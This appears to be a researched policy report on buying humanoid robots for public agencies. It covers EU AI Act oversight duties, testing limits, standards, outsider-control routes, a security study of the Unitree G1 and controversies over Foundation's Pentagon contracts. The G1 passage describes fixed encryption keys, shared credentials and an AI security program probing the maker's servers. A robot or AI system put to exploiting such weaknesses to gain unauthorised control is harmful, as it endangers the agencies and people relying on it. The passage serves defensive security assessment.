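The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to public bodies as well as companies. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes many in policing and border control, and some in the dispatch of emergency services. Agencies that use such systems must assign trained people to oversee them, and must keep any automatic logs under the agency's control for at least six months. Many public bodies must also assess the systems' effects on people's rights before using them. These duties are being phased in, and most did not yet apply in late 2026.

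When a system identifies someone at a distance, the Act generally requires two qualified people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. A robot that blocked a traveller as soon as its software matched her face would break that rule. However, European or national law can waive the requirement for police and border work where it would be disproportionate. A robot that only carries crates is not high-risk just because a public body owns it, though machinery safety rules may apply.

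The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including those that a private contractor operates. The exemption depends on use rather than ownership, so if an army lent its supply robot to the border police, the robot would lose it for that work. The law of war still applies to exempt robots, but it does not require an army to keep six months of logs.

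### What a passed test proves

In acceptance testing, a buyer checks that a product meets the contract before accepting it. Under the standard terms of US government supply contracts, acceptance is final except for hidden defects, fraud or gross mistakes amounting to fraud. If an agency forgot to require a test on wet concrete, it may therefore have little claim against the maker when the robot slips there.

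Short trials provide little evidence about rare accidents. If a robot completes 100 trips without falling, its true fall rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At 50 trips a day, that rate would mean 1.5 falls a day. Showing that the robot falls less than once in 1,000 trips would take about 3,000 trips without a fall.

Where a robot is tested matters as much as how many trials it gets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain that developers who repeatedly adjust a system can fit it too closely to the place where they test it. It may then do badly even in surroundings that were part of its training, if nobody tested it there. They are writing about weapons that use AI, but a supply robot adjusted for months in one dry warehouse could have the same problem. They also find that current certification procedures, which were developed around conventional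 systems, offer little guidance on AI.

In April 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a proposed benchmark for humanoid robots. It is a compact set of movement and handling tasks, including work in confined spaces, taken mostly from NIST's existing standard tests. The tasks represent the minimum a buyer should expect from any commercial humanoid, whether for a factory, a home or a hospital. NIST plans to give the test apparatus to a limited number of American makers and test centres and to publish the designs.

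Participation would be voluntary, and makers could run the tests themselves. NIST would combine the results to show the state of the art, under agreements that protect each company's secrets. That should encourage makers to take part, but a fire chief might not be able to look up how a particular robot did. A buyer who wants that result should require it in the contract, ideally along with an independent repeat of the test.

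Safety standards for robots that have to balance are at an early stage. Many existing rules rely on cutting the power to make a machine safe, but that would make a standing humanoid fall over. The International Organization for Standardization has begun work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that balance actively, which was still a working draft in 2025. Because the standard is for industrial robots, meeting it would not show that a robot is safe on a staircase in a burning building.

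Passing NIST's benchmark would show that one version of the robot did certain tasks under certain conditions, but not that a commander could change its orders or stop it in time. The benchmark requires only minimal reasoning and decision-making, which is sensible for a baseline but doesn't test the mission. An agency could do that by putting a commander and operator in charge, changing the order halfway through, weakening the radio link and sending a stand-in visitor into the yard. It would have to repeat the relevant parts after every major update.

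### How outsiders can take control

The depot's supplier changed a limit on the mission without speaking to the commander. The supplier meant no harm, and the depot allowed the change. Other outsiders can gain control in similar ways, and some may be hostile.

| Route | What an outsider could do | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Change the robot's limits or skills | Test each update, and keep the old version ready |
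| Cloud service | Change how the robot interprets orders, or stop it working by switching the service off | Run essential software on the robot or on the agency's own computers |
| Remote maintenance | See through the cameras, or move the robot | Keep access closed except for a named repair |
| Stolen credentials | Give orders that seem to come from the operator | Use different keys for each robot, and cancel stolen ones |

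An agency that delays every update for testing also delays repairs to security faults, so it needs a quick test for urgent repairs.

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, looked for security weaknesses in the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. He took the robot apart, copied and analysed its software, studied its encryption and watched its network traffic. The robot's configuration files had two layers of encryption, but the keys were fixed, so someone could decrypt the files away from the robot. The robot also stayed connected to outside servers and sent them data on its battery, movement, motors and software, without asking the user or offering a way to opt out.

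Other faults could help someone take control. Any program on the robot could read a private key used to log in to Unitree's servers. One program did not check the identity of the server it contacted, so an attacker on the network might be able to pose as that server and send commands. Mayoral-Vilches also reports that all devices use the same login credentials. If so, a thief who opened one robot might be able to impersonate others.

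He then installed an AI security program on the robot and had it look for ways into Unitree's servers. One server rejected a connection without credentials, and an attempt to reach another failed. The program found the robot's certificates and tried to use them, but he reports no successful login. He says he deliberately tampered with nothing. The experiment revealed possible ways in but did not demonstrate a break-in or the takeover of another robot.

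Some of his conclusions go much further than this evidence. He calls humanoids "pre-positioned cyber weapons awaiting activation", yet he gives the G1 a grade of B for security and cites a review that found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid. He lists sound and images among the data sent to outside servers in his abstract, but not in his conclusions. He works for a robot security company and recommends the kind of AI security tool he used. The faults in the keys and permissions are specific enough for other researchers to check, and deserve more weight than the language about weapons.

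The findings concern one model, and Unitree may have changed its software since September 2025. A police force that owns a G1 could block its connections to outside servers or keep it on a separate network. Mayoral-Vilches thinks only complete isolation can guarantee that no data leaves, but isolation would disable many of the robot's functions.

### Chinese suppliers and American restrictions

Because Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids, most public buyers will at least consider a Chinese robot. China's national committee on humanoid standards has 65 members, including a researcher from a major military electronics group and several from universities that do defence research. The founders of Unitree and AgiBot are vice chairs. Cheung expects the committee to require Chinese encryption, partly because one member leads a centre that promotes it. That requirement could make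 the robots harder to connect to foreign systems and might give Chinese authorities a way to supervise them. The prediction is plausible, but it rests largely on who sits on the committee, as does Cheung's warning about surveillance.

In July 2026 the United States banned most imports of new humanoid models, according to Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*. A robot counts as foreign-made unless domestic components make up more than 65 percent of its total cost through 2028, and 75 percent from 2029. The stated aim is an independent supply chain. Because the ban covers new models, it may do little about Chinese robots that American agencies already own.

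A cost threshold is also a poor security test. A robot that costs $100,000 to build could pass with nearly $35,000 of foreign parts, and a cheap radio module could matter more to security than the metal in the legs. An American robot can also be compromised by a stolen password or a bad update.

Some US laws restrict what the government can buy rather than what can be imported. The American Security Drone Act of 2023 bars federal agencies from buying most Chinese drones, but it covers aircraft, not humanoid robots. From 30 June 2026, another law bars the Pentagon from contracting directly with companies on its list of Chinese military companies. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon added Unitree to the list in February 2026. The list changes, so a buyer would need to check the current official version to confirm that Unitree is on it.

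### Foundation's $24 million

Buyers still need to ask who controls a robot maker when the company is American. In April 2026, Foundation Future Industries, which makes the Phantom, appeared to have won a large Pentagon contract. Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* described a recent award to test robots that could breach enemy sites. Eric Trump, the president's son, was an investor in the company and its chief strategy adviser, and he promoted it on the channel.

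The $24 million is the total for several research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force. They cover feasibility tests in inspection, logistics, weapons handling and breaching, and none is a bulk order for robots. The Next Web also mentions a Phase 3 designation under the government's small-business research programme, which it describes as making Foundation an approved military vendor. Phase 3 lets an agency award work that builds on earlier research in the programme without holding a new competition, but it does not certify that the robot works.

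IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal*, drawing on CNBC and WIRED, reports that Foundation acquired several of the contracts behind this money when it bought Boardwalk Robotics, a Florida company, in late 2024. Others came through a research partner, IHMC, the laboratory that entered Alex in the Army's humanoid competition. Foundation based the Phantom MK-1 on a Boardwalk robot also called Alex.

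This history weakens an accusation Senator Elizabeth Warren made against the company. On 23 April, she wrote that Eric Trump had bragged on television about winning "ANOTHER" contract from the Trump administration, and said it looked like "corruption in plain sight", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What is the humanoid robot startup backed by Eric Trump?*. But he joined Foundation in 2026, so his role there cannot explain contracts that Boardwalk held before the purchase. Warren's mistake is understandable, because the publicity had presented the money as a new success for Foundation.

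A Foundation spokesperson replied that Trump had been an investor before he became an adviser, and that he and the company both wanted to bring manufacturing back to the United States. That explains how he came to the company but does not address the concern about a conflict of interest, since an investor gains if the company wins more contracts. Trump's own spokesperson answered more directly that he has no part in Foundation's management, strategy or government contracts. That is hard to fully reconcile with his title of chief strategy adviser, though the title may be mostly for publicity. The White House also denies any conflict of interest, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *War of Aggression on Iran* (2026).

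Favouritism could occur even if Trump negotiated nothing. In a letter to the defence secretary about the family's wider investments, Warren and Blumenthal argue that officials might favour a company to please the president, and that the Pentagon has no controls to prevent this. In August, lawmakers asked the Pentagon's inspector general to review awards to companies with ties to the family (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). None of this shows that an official favoured Foundation. The Pentagon could make later awards easier to trust by publishing who first won each contract, when, and who decided to extend it.

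Foundation's finances are a more immediate problem for a buyer. The company missed payroll on 30 October 2026, and its staff lost their health insurance in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Crisis at Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup as Workers Lose Health Insurance*. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, is the only board member and borrowed $4.6 million from the company in 2025. He says the loan is unrelated to the cash shortage. The Korea Times' *S. Korean firm plans $150 mil. lifeline for Eric Trump-backed robot maker* (2026) reports that Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate, is considering investing $150 million. Pathak told staff that the missed pay was a timing problem and did not threaten the company's existence.

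Base Group is a foreign investor with business ties to the Trump Organization, so its investment could also bring Foundation a new political controversy. If the investment falls through, an agency with Phantoms could lose the engineers who repair security faults. An agency that leases the robots, at $100,000 a year each, may also have to return them if a creditor takes over the company. Before it depends on such a robot, an agency should secure the right to keep using it and have a third party hold the source code and the keys needed to issue updates. The agency would also need engineers who could use the code and keys.
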